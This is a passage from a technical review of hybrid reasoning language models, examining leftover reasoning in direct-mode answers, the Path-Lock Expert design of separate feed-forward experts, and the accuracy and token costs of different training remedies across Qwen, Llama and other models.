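Some of the remainder could be new skill. In both studies, direct mode after training was still less accurate than the original model's thinking mode. That would be true if the model were re-using an existing ability, but also if it had learned a modest new one. Liu and Honavar suggest comparing trained models with the original's thinking mode at several token limits, to distinguish more efficient reasoning from higher maximum accuracy. Both studies also tested only competition mathematics, where long reasoning helps a lot. Training a model to write better emails in direct mode might not move it toward thinking mode at all.

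### The residue that was there before

The main results concern further training that researchers gave to finished hybrid models, so they do not explain the residue that Wang and colleagues measured in models as released.

One of Liu and Honavar's side experiments comes closer. They steered the untrained models in direct mode away from thinking mode, by the full distance between the two modes. In Qwen3-8B, reasoning words fell from 3.1 to 1.3 per 1,000 tokens, answers became a quarter shorter and accuracy fell from 0.178 to 0.111. We would expect this if ordinary direct answers already draw a little on thinking mode. But the steering puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself, so some of the lost accuracy could be damage from the steering. MiniCPM's result looks more like damage, since the share of its answers stuck in repetition rose from 32 to 71 percent.

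Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, estimated which attention heads contribute to the output of the released Qwen3-8B in each of its two modes. The two sets largely overlapped, though direct mode used many additional heads. The researchers found no heads that worked only in thinking mode. The overlap is weak evidence that the modes share machinery, because one network will probably use many of the same heads for any two ways of answering a mathematics problem. Measuring the overlap between two unrelated tasks would help show whether the overlap between the modes is unusually high.

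Park and colleagues also switched off some of the heads that appeared only in direct mode. Accuracy rose from 30.0 to 36.6 percent on AIME 2024 and from 13.3 to 20.0 percent on AIME 2025, but fell from 67.4 to 61.4 percent on AMC. Each AIME gain is two more problems out of 30. The experiment doesn't show that these heads carry a residue of reasoning training or that removing them would reliably improve direct answers.

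Zhu and colleagues' attention results suggest another possible source of reflection words in direct answers. If a few heads keep the model in direct mode, a temporary drop in their attention to the empty block might lead the model to write "wait". Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to measure those heads' attention just before such words appear.

### Reasoning training builds on what was already there

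The two modes could share representations because reasoning training reused ones the model already had. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this for backtracking, which means dropping one line of reasoning to try another. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training that base model on long reasoning traces.

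Researchers ran reasoning traces through the base model and computed the average difference between its activations shortly before backtracking and its activations elsewhere. Adding this difference, which is a direction in activation space, to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack, writing "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding it to the base model had no such effect, although the direction already existed there before reasoning training. The effect on the reasoning model did not come simply from making the word "wait" more probable.

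This matters for contamination because the direction is active in many places where the model does not backtrack. If ordinary text often activates a direction that reasoning training has connected to self-checking, direct answers could sometimes activate it too. That is only an inference, since the reasoning model had no trained direct mode. Ward and colleagues studied one pair of models, and they also found backtracking where the direction was not active, so the direction is at most one part of the mechanism.

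How much a reasoning model reuses from its base model may depend on the training method. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models by steering their base models. They sorted sentences from reasoning traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a steering direction in the base model for each kind. The base model then wrote the answer. Where its next token differed from the reasoning model's choice, they used the reasoning model's activations to select which direction to add.

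Steering recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained with reinforcement learning alone, but only 11 percent for four models trained with SFT on another model's traces. The difference also appeared between models of the same size. On MATH500, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 61 percent. When the target was the version trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 95.8 percent, steering raised the base model's score to 81.8 percent. When the target was the SFT version, which scored 97.5 percent, steering raised it to only 66.4 percent.

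Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while SFT on another model's traces also changes the abilities themselves. Steering with random directions lowered accuracy, so the trained directions do matter. But the reconstruction relies heavily on the full reasoning model, which runs alongside and determines when and how to steer. They also acknowledge that the low figure for SFT could reflect the limits of their steering directions.

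If they are right, SFT on long traces should disturb more of what direct answers depend on than reinforcement learning does. That would fit the resignation email example from Huan and colleagues, where SFT changed far more of the wording. The smaller Qwen3 models, which most of the experiments inside the network use, would also be a special case because they learned both modes by imitating larger models.

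## Giving each mode its own parameters

If examples of the two modes pull the same weights in different directions, one remedy is to give each mode its own weights. Two separate models would separate the modes completely but take twice the memory. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which each mode has its own copy of part of the network and the two share the rest.

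### How Path-Lock Expert works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token's activations separately. Path-Lock Expert keeps one set of attention weights but makes two copies of every feed-forward layer. The copies are known as experts, and one serves thinking mode while the other serves direct mode:

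$$a=h+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h)),\qquad h'=a+\mathrm{FF}_r(\mathrm{norm}(a))$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations entering the layer, $h'$ is the list leaving it, and norm rescales the activations. The index $r$ is 1 in thinking mode and 0 in direct mode. Only the feed-forward step depends on $r$.

The last control token in the prompt sets $r$, which stays fixed in every layer for the whole response. The software looks for control tokens only in the prompt, so the model can't switch experts by writing "/think" in its response. If the prompt has no control token, the software uses the direct expert by default or, in a stricter setting, stops with an error.

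Both experts begin as exact copies of the feed-forward layers in an existing model. Wang and colleagues then fine-tune the whole network on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. Each example updates the shared weights and the expert for its mode. Long reasoning traces therefore never change the direct expert, but they change the attention weights it depends on.

Only one expert runs at a time, so each token takes as much computation as before. The model needs about 1.67 times the memory of the original because it holds a second set of feed-forward layers, which make up roughly two-thirds of the weights. This is about a sixth less memory than two separate models would need. The paper's figure of about 33 percent expresses the same saving as a share of one model. Switching modes partway through a conversation requires reprocessing the earlier turns, because the other expert would have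 computed different activations for them.

*Metis-HOME* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already split the feed-forward layers this way in a model that answers questions about images. Instead of a control token, that model uses a router, a small added network that learns during fine-tuning to pick the expert for each query. The router sent 78 to 98 percent of queries to the thinking expert on several mathematics benchmarks, but as few as 2 to 5 percent on general ones. This design suits a system that selects the mode automatically. Path-Lock Expert doesn't need a router because the user selects the mode.

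### Why separate weights might help

Wang and colleagues support the design with a calculation about a single training step. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_0$ be the gradient for direct examples and $g_1$ the gradient for thinking examples, with $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ their shares of the data. An ordinary hybrid model follows the weighted average of the two. For a small step, this makes direct mode worse whenever

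$$g_0\cdot g_1<-\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1}\lVert g_0\rVert^2$$

Suppose a model has two weights and equal numbers of examples in each mode, with $g_0=(1,0)$ and $g_1=(-3,1)$. The left side is −3 and the right side is −1, so the condition holds. The average gradient is (−1, 0.5), so training moves the weights along (1, −0.5). This raises the first weight, although lowering it would reduce the direct-mode loss. With separate experts, the direct expert is updated using $g_0$ alone, so its first weight goes down. If training sums the loss over tokens, long traces make this conflict more likely because they contain a large share of the tokens.

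The calculation shows when interference would occur, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the two gradients in a real model to check whether it does. They also prove that, with the shared weights fixed, two experts can fit the training data at least as well as one, because the two experts could be identical. This doesn't guarantee better answers to new questions. In both results, the attention weights are still exposed to examples of both modes.

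### Results on Qwen3-4B

The main experiment starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the direct-only model that writes long answers to contest problems. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 54,000 examples based on a collection called Superior-Reasoning. Half were long reasoning traces. The other half were direct answers that Qwen3-235B wrote in direct mode, and the researchers kept only those that were correct, reasonably short and free of reflection words. Their baseline is an ordinary model with one set of feed-forward layers, which they say they trained on the same examples. These are the results in direct mode:

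| Questions | Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Ordinary | 35.33 | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| AIME24 | Path-Lock | 44.67 | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| MMLU-STEM | Ordinary | 86.71 | 264 | 0.06 |
| MMLU-STEM | Path-Lock | 86.61 | 180 | 0.02 |
| Full MMLU | Ordinary | 75.58 | 189 | 0.16 |
| Full MMLU | Path-Lock | 75.60 | 117 | 0.00 |

On AIME24, separate experts removed 94 percent of the reflection words and more than half of the tokens. The data filter can't explain the difference if both models learned from the same filtered answers. The accuracy gain is less certain because it amounts to about three problems out of 30. On the two easier sets, accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less, but answers were a third shorter. Thinking mode kept its accuracy on those two sets, though its answers were 8 to 14 percent longer.

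The ordinary model's 6.01 reflection words are almost three times the starting model's count. Fine-tuning on a mixture of the two modes therefore made direct mode more contaminated, at least on contest mathematics, even though none of the direct examples contained a reflection word. The Path-Lock model ended with far fewer reflection words than the starting model. But neither trained model matched the starting model's accuracy on AIME24, which was 63 percent with 9,932 tokens per answer.

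Wang and colleagues also built a Path-Lock model from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. Each cell gives the direct-mode result for the released hybrid first, then for the Path-Lock model.

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.2 → 80.8 | 1,004 → 677 | 0.12 → 0.13 |
| AIME24 | 20.7 → 40.0 | 4,636 → 5,597 | 2.54 → 0.39 |
| MMLU-STEM | 84.5 → 83.7 | 612 → 253 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
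| GPQA-Diamond | 42.8 → 40.0 | 1,504 → 402 | 0.08 → 0.00 |

Direct answers became much shorter on three of the four sets and lost one to three points of accuracy. On AIME24, accuracy nearly doubled and answers grew longer, though another table in the paper gives their new length as 4,708 tokens instead of 5,597, which would be almost no change. This comparison doesn't include an ordinary fine-tuned model, so any of these changes could come from the new training data.

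In thinking mode, AIME24 answers grew from 11,596 to 31,733 tokens while accuracy fell from 61.7 to 60.0 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, answers more than tripled in length and accuracy fell by 5 points. The long traces in Superior-Reasoning are a likely cause, since adding a second expert should not in itself lengthen the first one's answers.

### Longer answers and a mismatched baseline on Qwen2.5-7B

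The results for Qwen2.5-7B look more impressive but are harder to trust. Each cell gives the ordinary fine-tuned model's direct-mode result, then the Path-Lock model's.

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 63.6 → 83.2 | 593 → 614 | 0.31 → 0.01 |
| AIME24 | 3.3 → 26.0 | 1,037 → 1,329 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.0 → 30.0 | 2,910 → 3,857 | 3.22 → 0.00 |
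| MMLU-STEM | 59.4 → 92.2 | 774 → 139 | 0.83 → 0.00 |

On GPQA-Diamond, reflection words disappeared from the direct answers, but the answers grew by a third and accuracy stayed the same. They were five times as long as those of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached the same accuracy with 775 tokens.

An appendix to *Path-Lock Expert* states that the ordinary and Path-Lock models were trained on the same examples, with direct answers from Qwen3-235B. This can't be right for Qwen2.5-7B. The ordinary model's MATH500 results, 63.56 percent accuracy and 593.09 tokens, exactly match those Wang and colleagues reported in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* for their two-phase recipe, which used 140,000 OpenR1-Math examples with direct answers from NuminaMath.

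The Path-Lock results in the table also seem to come from two different models. On MATH500 and AIME24, the answer lengths match a version that Wang and colleagues trained on OpenR1 data for an ablation, an experiment that changes one factor at a time. On the other two test sets, they match a version trained on Superior-Reasoning. The first two rows may therefore be a fair comparison, though not the one the paper describes, while the last two change the data as well as the architecture.

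Even the result in the first row needs replication. A Path-Lock model trained from the hybrid Qwen3-4B on a smaller OpenR1 set scored only 51.6 percent on MATH500 in direct mode. It would be odd for the older Qwen2.5 to gain so much more from the same kind of data.

The 92.2 percent on MMLU-STEM is even odder, because it is higher than the 88.9 percent the same model scored in thinking mode and about 26 to 30 points above the original Instruct model's score. Both Path-Lock scores are multiples of 1/90, as are most of the paper's other Path-Lock results on this benchmark. This suggests that the researchers tested those models on only 90 questions, perhaps an easy selection, but tested the baseline on the full set.

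### Two specialists and their average

To measure the harm from sharing weights between the modes, Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no post-training. They trained one specialist only on thinking examples and another only on direct examples, then averaged the two specialists' weights to make a merged model. They also trained a Path-Lock model on both kinds of data.

| Model | AIME24 accuracy (%) | AIME24 tokens | AIME24 reflection words | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 reflection words |
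|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking specialist | 22.0 | 28,895 | 13.53 | 80.5 | 10,390 | 4.73 |
| Path-Lock, thinking | 21.3 | 27,698 | 12.37 | 82.4 | 8,514 | 4.64 |
| Direct specialist | 4.7 | 941 | 0.07 | 64.3 | 358 | 0.02 |
| Path-Lock, direct | 3.3 | 1,244 | 0.09 | 64.5 | 368 | 0.02 |
| Merged specialists | 9.3 | 4,062 | 3.76 | 66.5 | 1,044 | 2.12 |

The Path-Lock model performs nearly as well in each mode as a separate specialist. Its direct answers contain no more self-checking than those of a model that never saw a reasoning trace, except on AIME24, where the difference of 0.02 words per answer is too small to interpret. On GPQA-Diamond they contain less. Sharing attention weights with thinking mode during this training seems to have caused almost no contamination.

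The merged model always answers in a style between those of the two specialists. On AIME24 it used about 50 times as many reflection words as the direct specialist and was less than half as accurate as the thinking specialist. Plain averaging therefore doesn't produce two modes in one set of weights. Few people would expect it to, because the merged model has no way to switch between them.

The experiment lacks a more useful comparison, an ordinary model trained from the same base on both kinds of data. Without it, the results show that separate experts are enough to separate the modes cleanly when training starts from this base, but not that they are necessary.

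### Where the remaining residue sits

Path-Lock models still use a few reflection words in direct mode, and the number depends on the starting model. All three models below learned from Superior-Reasoning.

| Starting model | Reflection words, AIME24 | Reflection words, MATH500 | Direct tokens, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.00 | 4,120 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 4,101 |
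| Qwen3-4B (hybrid) | 0.39 | 0.13 | 5,597 |

The order matches how often the models used reflection words before this training. On AIME24, Qwen2.5 used none, the direct-only Qwen3 used 2.06 per answer, and the hybrid used 2.54 in direct mode. Wang and colleagues suggest that intensive post-training had "contaminated" the Qwen3 models, and that the contamination is in the attention weights, which both modes still share.

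The first half of this explanation is plausible, but three models from two generations are weak evidence, and 0.35 and 0.39 are too close to rank. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.00 reflection words on AIME24 for the direct-only Qwen3, which would have put it level with or below Qwen2.5. Answer lengths don't follow the same pattern either, since Qwen2.5 and the direct-only Qwen3 wrote equally long answers after training. The starting model therefore seems to have affected the wording more than the length.

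Nobody has tested the second half. The direct expert begins as a copy of the starting model's feed-forward layers, so it includes whatever changes reasoning training made to them, and fine-tuning on direct answers may not have erased them all. The remaining traces could therefore be in the attention weights, the direct expert, or both. The finding that a small group of attention heads keeps Qwen3-8B in direct mode makes attention a plausible location, but it doesn't rule out the feed-forward layers.

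A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving each mode its own attention weights as well. If the residue persisted, shared attention could not be the cause. Another test would keep the hybrid's attention weights but start the direct expert from the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, which never had reasoning training. The mismatched parts might work badly together at first, so the model would probably need extra training.

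The specialist experiment gives some support to the idea that the residue comes with the starting weights, because the Path-Lock model built from Qwen3-4B-Base had almost none. But the paper also reports that another Path-Lock model, built from the same base and trained on Superior-Reasoning, gave direct answers to AIME24 that averaged 16,384 tokens, apparently the maximum allowed, and contained no reflection words. The two experiments must have differed in their data or training, so they can't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

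### Architecture or training data?

Wang and colleagues call controllable hybrid thinking "fundamentally an architectural problem". Their own comparison of datasets makes this hard to accept for accuracy. These are AIME24 scores in direct mode for models that started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507:

| Training data | Ordinary model (%) | Path-Lock (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1 | not reported | 14.00 |
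| Superior-Reasoning | 35.33 | 44.67 |

Changing the data raised the Path-Lock model's accuracy by about 31 points, while changing the architecture raised it by 9. The data change combined several differences, since OpenR1 was smaller and easier than Superior-Reasoning and its direct answers came from a different source. Qwen2.5-7B instead did better with OpenR1, scoring 83.2 percent on MATH500 compared with 74.8 percent with Superior-Reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the data should suit the starting model.

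The architecture seems to affect leftover reasoning in direct answers more than the training data does. With Superior-Reasoning as the training data, separate experts cut reflection words on AIME24 from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer. Changing the data had a much smaller effect in the Path-Lock model built from the hybrid Qwen3-4B, whose direct answers averaged 0.00 reflection words after training on OpenR1 and 0.39 after Superior-Reasoning. The answers were also about six times as long after Superior-Reasoning, which left more room for such words.

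The accuracy comparison is more closely matched for Llama-3.1-8B, because the Path-Lock model and its baseline both learned from 20,000 OpenR1 examples. The paper compares the Path-Lock model only with the two-phase schedule, which tends to lower direct accuracy when the training set is small. The table adds the mixed schedule from Wang and colleagues' earlier paper. That schedule is more like the way they train Path-Lock models. All figures are direct-mode accuracy in percent.

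| Questions | Ordinary, two-phase | Ordinary, mixed | Path-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 56.0 |
| AIME24 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.7 | 32.5 | 32.0 |
| MMLU-STEM | 53.4 | 59.9 | 76.7 |

In the comparison with the mixed schedule, the gain on GPQA-Diamond disappears. The large gain on MMLU-STEM may again come from a set of 90 questions, since 76.7 percent is 69 out of 90. The remaining gains of 6 to 7 points on the two mathematics sets suggest that separate experts help accuracy somewhat. The paper doesn't report answer lengths or counts of reflection words for Llama, so the direct expert may have gained those points by reasoning for longer.

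The full MMLU comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A table in *Path-Lock Expert* lists the Path-Lock model at 73.4 percent in direct mode and ordinary fine-tuning at 57.1 percent. It labels both as Qwen3-4B, but the 57.1 percent is the earlier paper's result for Qwen2.5-7B. The two architectures differed by 0.02 points when Wang and colleagues compared them from the same Qwen3 starting model.

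Wang and colleagues also considered whether their direct mode scored well because of the style of the Qwen3-235B answers rather than the architecture. They retrained a Path-Lock model on shorter direct answers, which a stronger model had condensed from full reasoning traces. Direct accuracy fell from 40.0 to 3.3 percent on AIME24 and from 80.8 to 64.3 percent on MATH500. They argue that if a bias toward the teacher's style explained the scores, the condensed answers should have helped, so they take the fall as evidence for the architecture.

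The result fits the opposite reading at least as well, because the architecture stayed the same while training on new direct answers removed nearly all of the accuracy on hard problems. The caption names Qwen3-4B-Base, but the "original data" scores are those of the Path-Lock model built from the hybrid, so the starting model may also have changed. Training an ordinary model on the condensed answers from the same starting weights would show how much direct accuracy separate experts can protect when the data are poor.

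## What cleaner separation costs in accuracy

Removing reasoning from direct answers can make those answers less accurate. Training on more direct examples, a common way to remove it, can also make thinking mode less accurate. Either loss can occur without the other, so developers need to measure accuracy separately in each mode.

### Accuracy lost in direct mode

The table gives results without and with each remedy. The first five rows are from experiments by Wang and colleagues. For the last row, Zhu and colleagues removed thinking-like activity inside a trained model, an experiment that nobody would deploy as a remedy.

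| Remedy | Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 60.1 → 63.9 | 2,214 → 776 |
| Different questions for each mode | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 63.2 → 56.1 | 1,086 → 885 |
| Two-phase training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 63.2 → 51.9 | 1,086 → 640 |
| Combined recipe | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 63.2 → 63.6 | 1,086 → 586 |
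| Combined recipe | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-STEM | 81.0 → 60.6 | 2,014 → 957 |
| Separate experts (Path-Lock) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, AIME24 | 35.3 → 44.7 | 8,665 → 4,101 |
| Per-question length cap | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, five mathematics sets | 40.0 → 41.0 | 6,352 → 5,893 |
| Penalty on self-talk (PatternRL) | Qwen3-VL-8B, PatternEval | 50.6 → 50.7 | – |
| Resetting eight think dimensions | Qwen3-8B after GRPO, AIME | 41.1 → 24.4 | 7,000 → 4,200 |

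The length-cap row compares the capped model with the finished AutoThink model and averages over both modes, because these models choose their own mode. PatternRL has no length entry because its main measure is how often answers fail. The table leaves out the ban on reflection words because it was tested only in thinking mode.

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. They do suggest that the loss in accuracy depends on what a remedy removes. The two largest losses, of 20 and 17 points, occurred where the original direct answers probably contained useful reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed where the removed text was mostly padding.

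Separate experts gave the best result, with half the tokens and higher accuracy, though the gain in accuracy is only about three problems.

### Why a fair comparison needs equal token budgets

Most of these remedies change both the style and the length of the model's answers. A longer answer gives a model more chances to try another method or catch a mistake, so higher accuracy may come from length alone. Release reports often omit answer length. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-32B in direct mode scores 31.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 18.9 percent for the older and larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The table doesn't include answer lengths, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from writing more.

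Giving both models the same upper limit doesn't make them use the same number of tokens. Zhu and colleagues allowed every answer up to 32,768 tokens, but Qwen3-8B's direct answers averaged about 2,700 tokens before training and 7,200 after it. To make token use more equal, researchers can stop all answers at the same, much lower limit and ask for a result, as Ma and colleagues did when they compared thinking with direct mode. They can also let the model that writes shorter answers try several times and take its most common answer.

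Wang and colleagues' matched models show how much this could matter. On MATH500, the copy trained only on direct examples scored 53.1 percent with 430 tokens per answer. The hybrid copy in direct mode scored 77.4 percent with 2,971 tokens. Judged by accuracy alone, the hybrid has much the better direct mode. But its direct answers contained 64,622 reflection words in total, compared with 105,655 in its thinking mode and none in the other copy's answers. (Because the hybrid's answer length is uncertain, these figures are better as an illustration than as a measurement.)

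Now suppose an application stops every answer at 1,000 tokens. The paper gives only the hybrid's average length, but the invented breakdown below reproduces both of its averages:

| Hybrid's direct answers | Share of answers (%) | Tokens each | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 500 | 85 |
| Long | 40 | 6,700 | 66 |

None of the long answers would finish, so the hybrid would score 60 percent of 85, or 51 percent. The direct-only copy rarely needs 1,000 tokens, so it would keep most of its 53 percent. The hybrid's 24-point lead would disappear without any change to either model.

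At a budget of about 3,000 tokens per question, the direct-only copy could instead answer seven times and take the most common answer. If it has a 60 percent chance of getting a question right and all its wrong answers agree, this vote would be right 71 percent of the time. With a 40 percent chance, voting would lower accuracy to 29 percent. Voting therefore helps most on questions the model can usually solve, and it might not close the whole gap.

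Voting has had mixed results in practice. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Voting raised accuracy on AIME24 from 55.0 to 76.7 percent but lowered it on GPQA-Diamond from 48.8 to 29.8 percent. The second change is large enough to suggest a problem with the scoring.

Comparing models at a single token budget can also mislead, because a low limit favours models that answer briefly and a high one favours models that reason at length. The most useful comparison would plot accuracy at several budgets, from a few hundred tokens to several thousand. None of the remedies in the table has such a curve published for direct mode.

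### Accuracy lost in thinking mode

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* tracks Qwen3-32B's scores in thinking mode through the last three stages of post-training, including fusion, the stage that added direct answers:

| Test | After reasoning training | After fusion | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
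| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| LengthCtrl (writing to a set length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |

Fusion lowered the score on contest mathematics by 1.9 points and on programming by 1.2. The mathematics score averages 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, so the drop is probably more than sampling noise. But thinking mode became much better at following instructions and rejecting false premises. The Qwen Team accepted the loss to get a more versatile model.

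The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities. This would be a different cause from interference between the modes, since a thinking-only model trained on translation and role-play might lose the same two points. The report doesn't include such a model as a control. Programming scores fell slightly more in the final stage than during fusion, which fits the team's explanation.

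After fusion, the model scored 88.7 on ThinkFollow, an internal test of whether it switches modes when control tokens appear in a conversation. The final stage raised the score to 98.9, but a model that switches almost perfectly could still show traces of reasoning in its direct answers.

In Wang and colleagues' matched test, the copy trained only on thinking examples scored 33.3 percent on AIME24, compared with 29.3 percent for the hybrid in thinking mode. Their MATH500 scores were nearly equal. The hybrid may have scored lower on AIME24 because it was trained on fewer thinking examples, about 44,000 compared with 80,000.

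Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the thinking data fixed while they added direct examples. Accuracy in thinking mode still fell by 2.5 points, and its responses shortened from roughly 7,000 tokens with the fewest direct examples to 5,700 with the most. Contamination can therefore also run the other way, with training on brief answers making the model think less.

Across the tested combinations of data ratio and training order, higher direct accuracy tended to go with lower thinking accuracy (correlation −0.58). This doesn't prove that improving one mode harms the other, because changing the ratio affects both. With equal amounts of each kind of data, whichever order was used, thinking mode was still more accurate than before the training, so the direct examples only reduced its gain.

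### Training on shorter traces

If long traces contaminate direct mode, a developer might try shortening them before training. To test how this affects reasoning, Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples from their OpenThoughts3 dataset and either removed self-reflection from the traces, identified by phrases such as "wait" and "but wait", or dropped every example whose trace was over a certain length.

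| Training data | Average trace, tokens | AIME24 (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 11,593 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 51.4 |
| Self-reflection removed | 328 | 5.0 | 61.8 | 26.3 |
| Traces over 2,048 tokens dropped | 1,343 | 16.7 | 70.2 | 34.2 |
| Traces over 4,096 tokens dropped | 2,305 | 18.3 | 74.6 | 39.9 |
| Traces over 8,192 tokens dropped | 4,775 | 22.0 | 79.6 | 42.3 |

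(The average also seems to include tests that the paper's table does not list, because it does not match the average of the listed scores.)

Guha and colleagues conclude that self-reflection and long reasoning are both essential to the model's performance, but the evidence is stronger for length than for reflection. Deleting a few phrases could not shorten a trace from 11,600 tokens to 330, so the procedure must have removed most of the surrounding reasoning too. A fair test of reflection would compare the result with deleting the same amount of other text. The length filters leave reflection in place, but they shrink the dataset and probably remove the hardest problems.

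How a developer shortens the traces also affects accuracy. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained models to do tasks on websites. The trained model completed 41.5 percent of tasks when the training data included the teacher's full reasoning, 33.6 percent when it included no reasoning, and only 26.8 percent when the reasoning was cut off after 250 characters. The model may have learned to stop in the middle of a thought. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports gains from trimming only the middle of each trace, though cutting too much lowered performance.

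Reinforcement learning can shorten reasoning with less loss of accuracy, because the model learns from its own complete solutions. In *ExpThink* (2026), training for shorter reasoning cut words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" by 78.8 percent, while accuracy rose from 50.3 to 52.3 percent. Much of the self-checking in a finished reasoning model can therefore be removed without lowering accuracy, even if a model needs to see long examples to learn the skill. None of these experiments measured a separate direct mode, so they show how shortening traces affects reasoning accuracy but not whether it would reduce contamination.

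### Why Qwen split its models and then returned to hybrids

Qwen began releasing separate Instruct and Thinking models in July 2025, three months after the Qwen3 hybrids. Qwen cited community input and further research, and VentureBeat reported that separating the models let the team optimise each one for its intended purpose.

The new models scored higher. The largest Thinking model scored 92.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 81.5 for the original hybrid in thinking mode, and 74.1 on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, compared with the hybrid's 55.7. *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* describes the largest Instruct model as the best non-reasoning model on most of the benchmarks reported. The split can't account for all of these gains, because Qwen also had three more months to improve its data and training. Having a separate model also did not guarantee short direct answers, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507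 still writes long solutions.

Junyang Lin, a member of the Qwen Team at the time, later argued in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the hard part of merging the modes is the data. Companies that use direct mode for rewriting, labelling or extracting information want brief, cheap answers in a fixed format. Thinking mode should spend more tokens on hard problems and explore alternatives. Unless the data is carefully selected, Lin writes, thinking mode becomes bloated and indecisive, while direct mode becomes less reliable and costs more than customers want to pay.

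gu-log's *From 'Thinking' to 'Doing'* (2026) dates the essay to late March 2026. Lin had left Alibaba, Qwen's parent company, by then, according to TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*. Lin admits that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merge against the quality and diversity of its data. This is valuable testimony from someone who saw the work, but the essay gives no measurements. The published scores for Qwen3-32B show only small losses in thinking mode, so if the merge did serious harm, it was probably to the length and reliability of direct answers, which the technical report measured less thoroughly.

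Lin's diagnosis also differs from that of *Path-Lock Expert*, which attributes the problem to the architecture. The two explanations are partly compatible, because conflicting data do less damage when each mode has some of its own weights.

The split did not last, as Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, and Qwen3.6, released in April, both offer reasoning and non-reasoning modes. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 122B A10B* lists the wait for the first token of the answer as 18.0 seconds with reasoning and 4.5 without. Its *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists 20.9 and 3.2 seconds for that smaller model. This measure would not detect leftover reasoning in a direct answer, because an answer that begins with visible reasoning starts just as quickly, although the user waits longer for the result.

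Most other developers have also kept both modes in one model. Lin cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The model in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* has the same design, and the PatternEval tests covered Kimi, Claude and GPT-5 models with thinking on and off. One model is cheaper to run and maintain than two, which may matter more to a developer than a point or two on contest mathematics. Lin thinks the best hybrid would offer a smooth range of effort, chosen to suit the task. "Residue" would then be harder to define, because some reasoning would be normal at every setting but the lowest.

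### Is the residue a fault?

Wang and colleagues treat reasoning in direct mode as a failure of control. A user who turns thinking off has asked for a fast, cheap answer, and the model should give one. After Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in direct mode, its answers became 2.7 times as long. A million such answers would cost about $20,200 instead of $7,600 at $2.80 per million output tokens, the price *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* lists for the largest Instruct model. The extra text may also do little for accuracy. When Guha and colleagues took several answers to each AIME24 problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the shortest was right 67 percent of the time and the longest 37 percent.

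The evidence against this view is that shorter answers can be worse. The combined recipe lowered the MMLU-STEM score by 20 points, and few users would accept that loss for shorter answers if they knew about it. Released models also rarely check their work openly on easier questions, so the waste may be small in ordinary use. The comparison of shortest and longest answers comes from a model that was always thinking, and even its shortest answers contained long reasoning.

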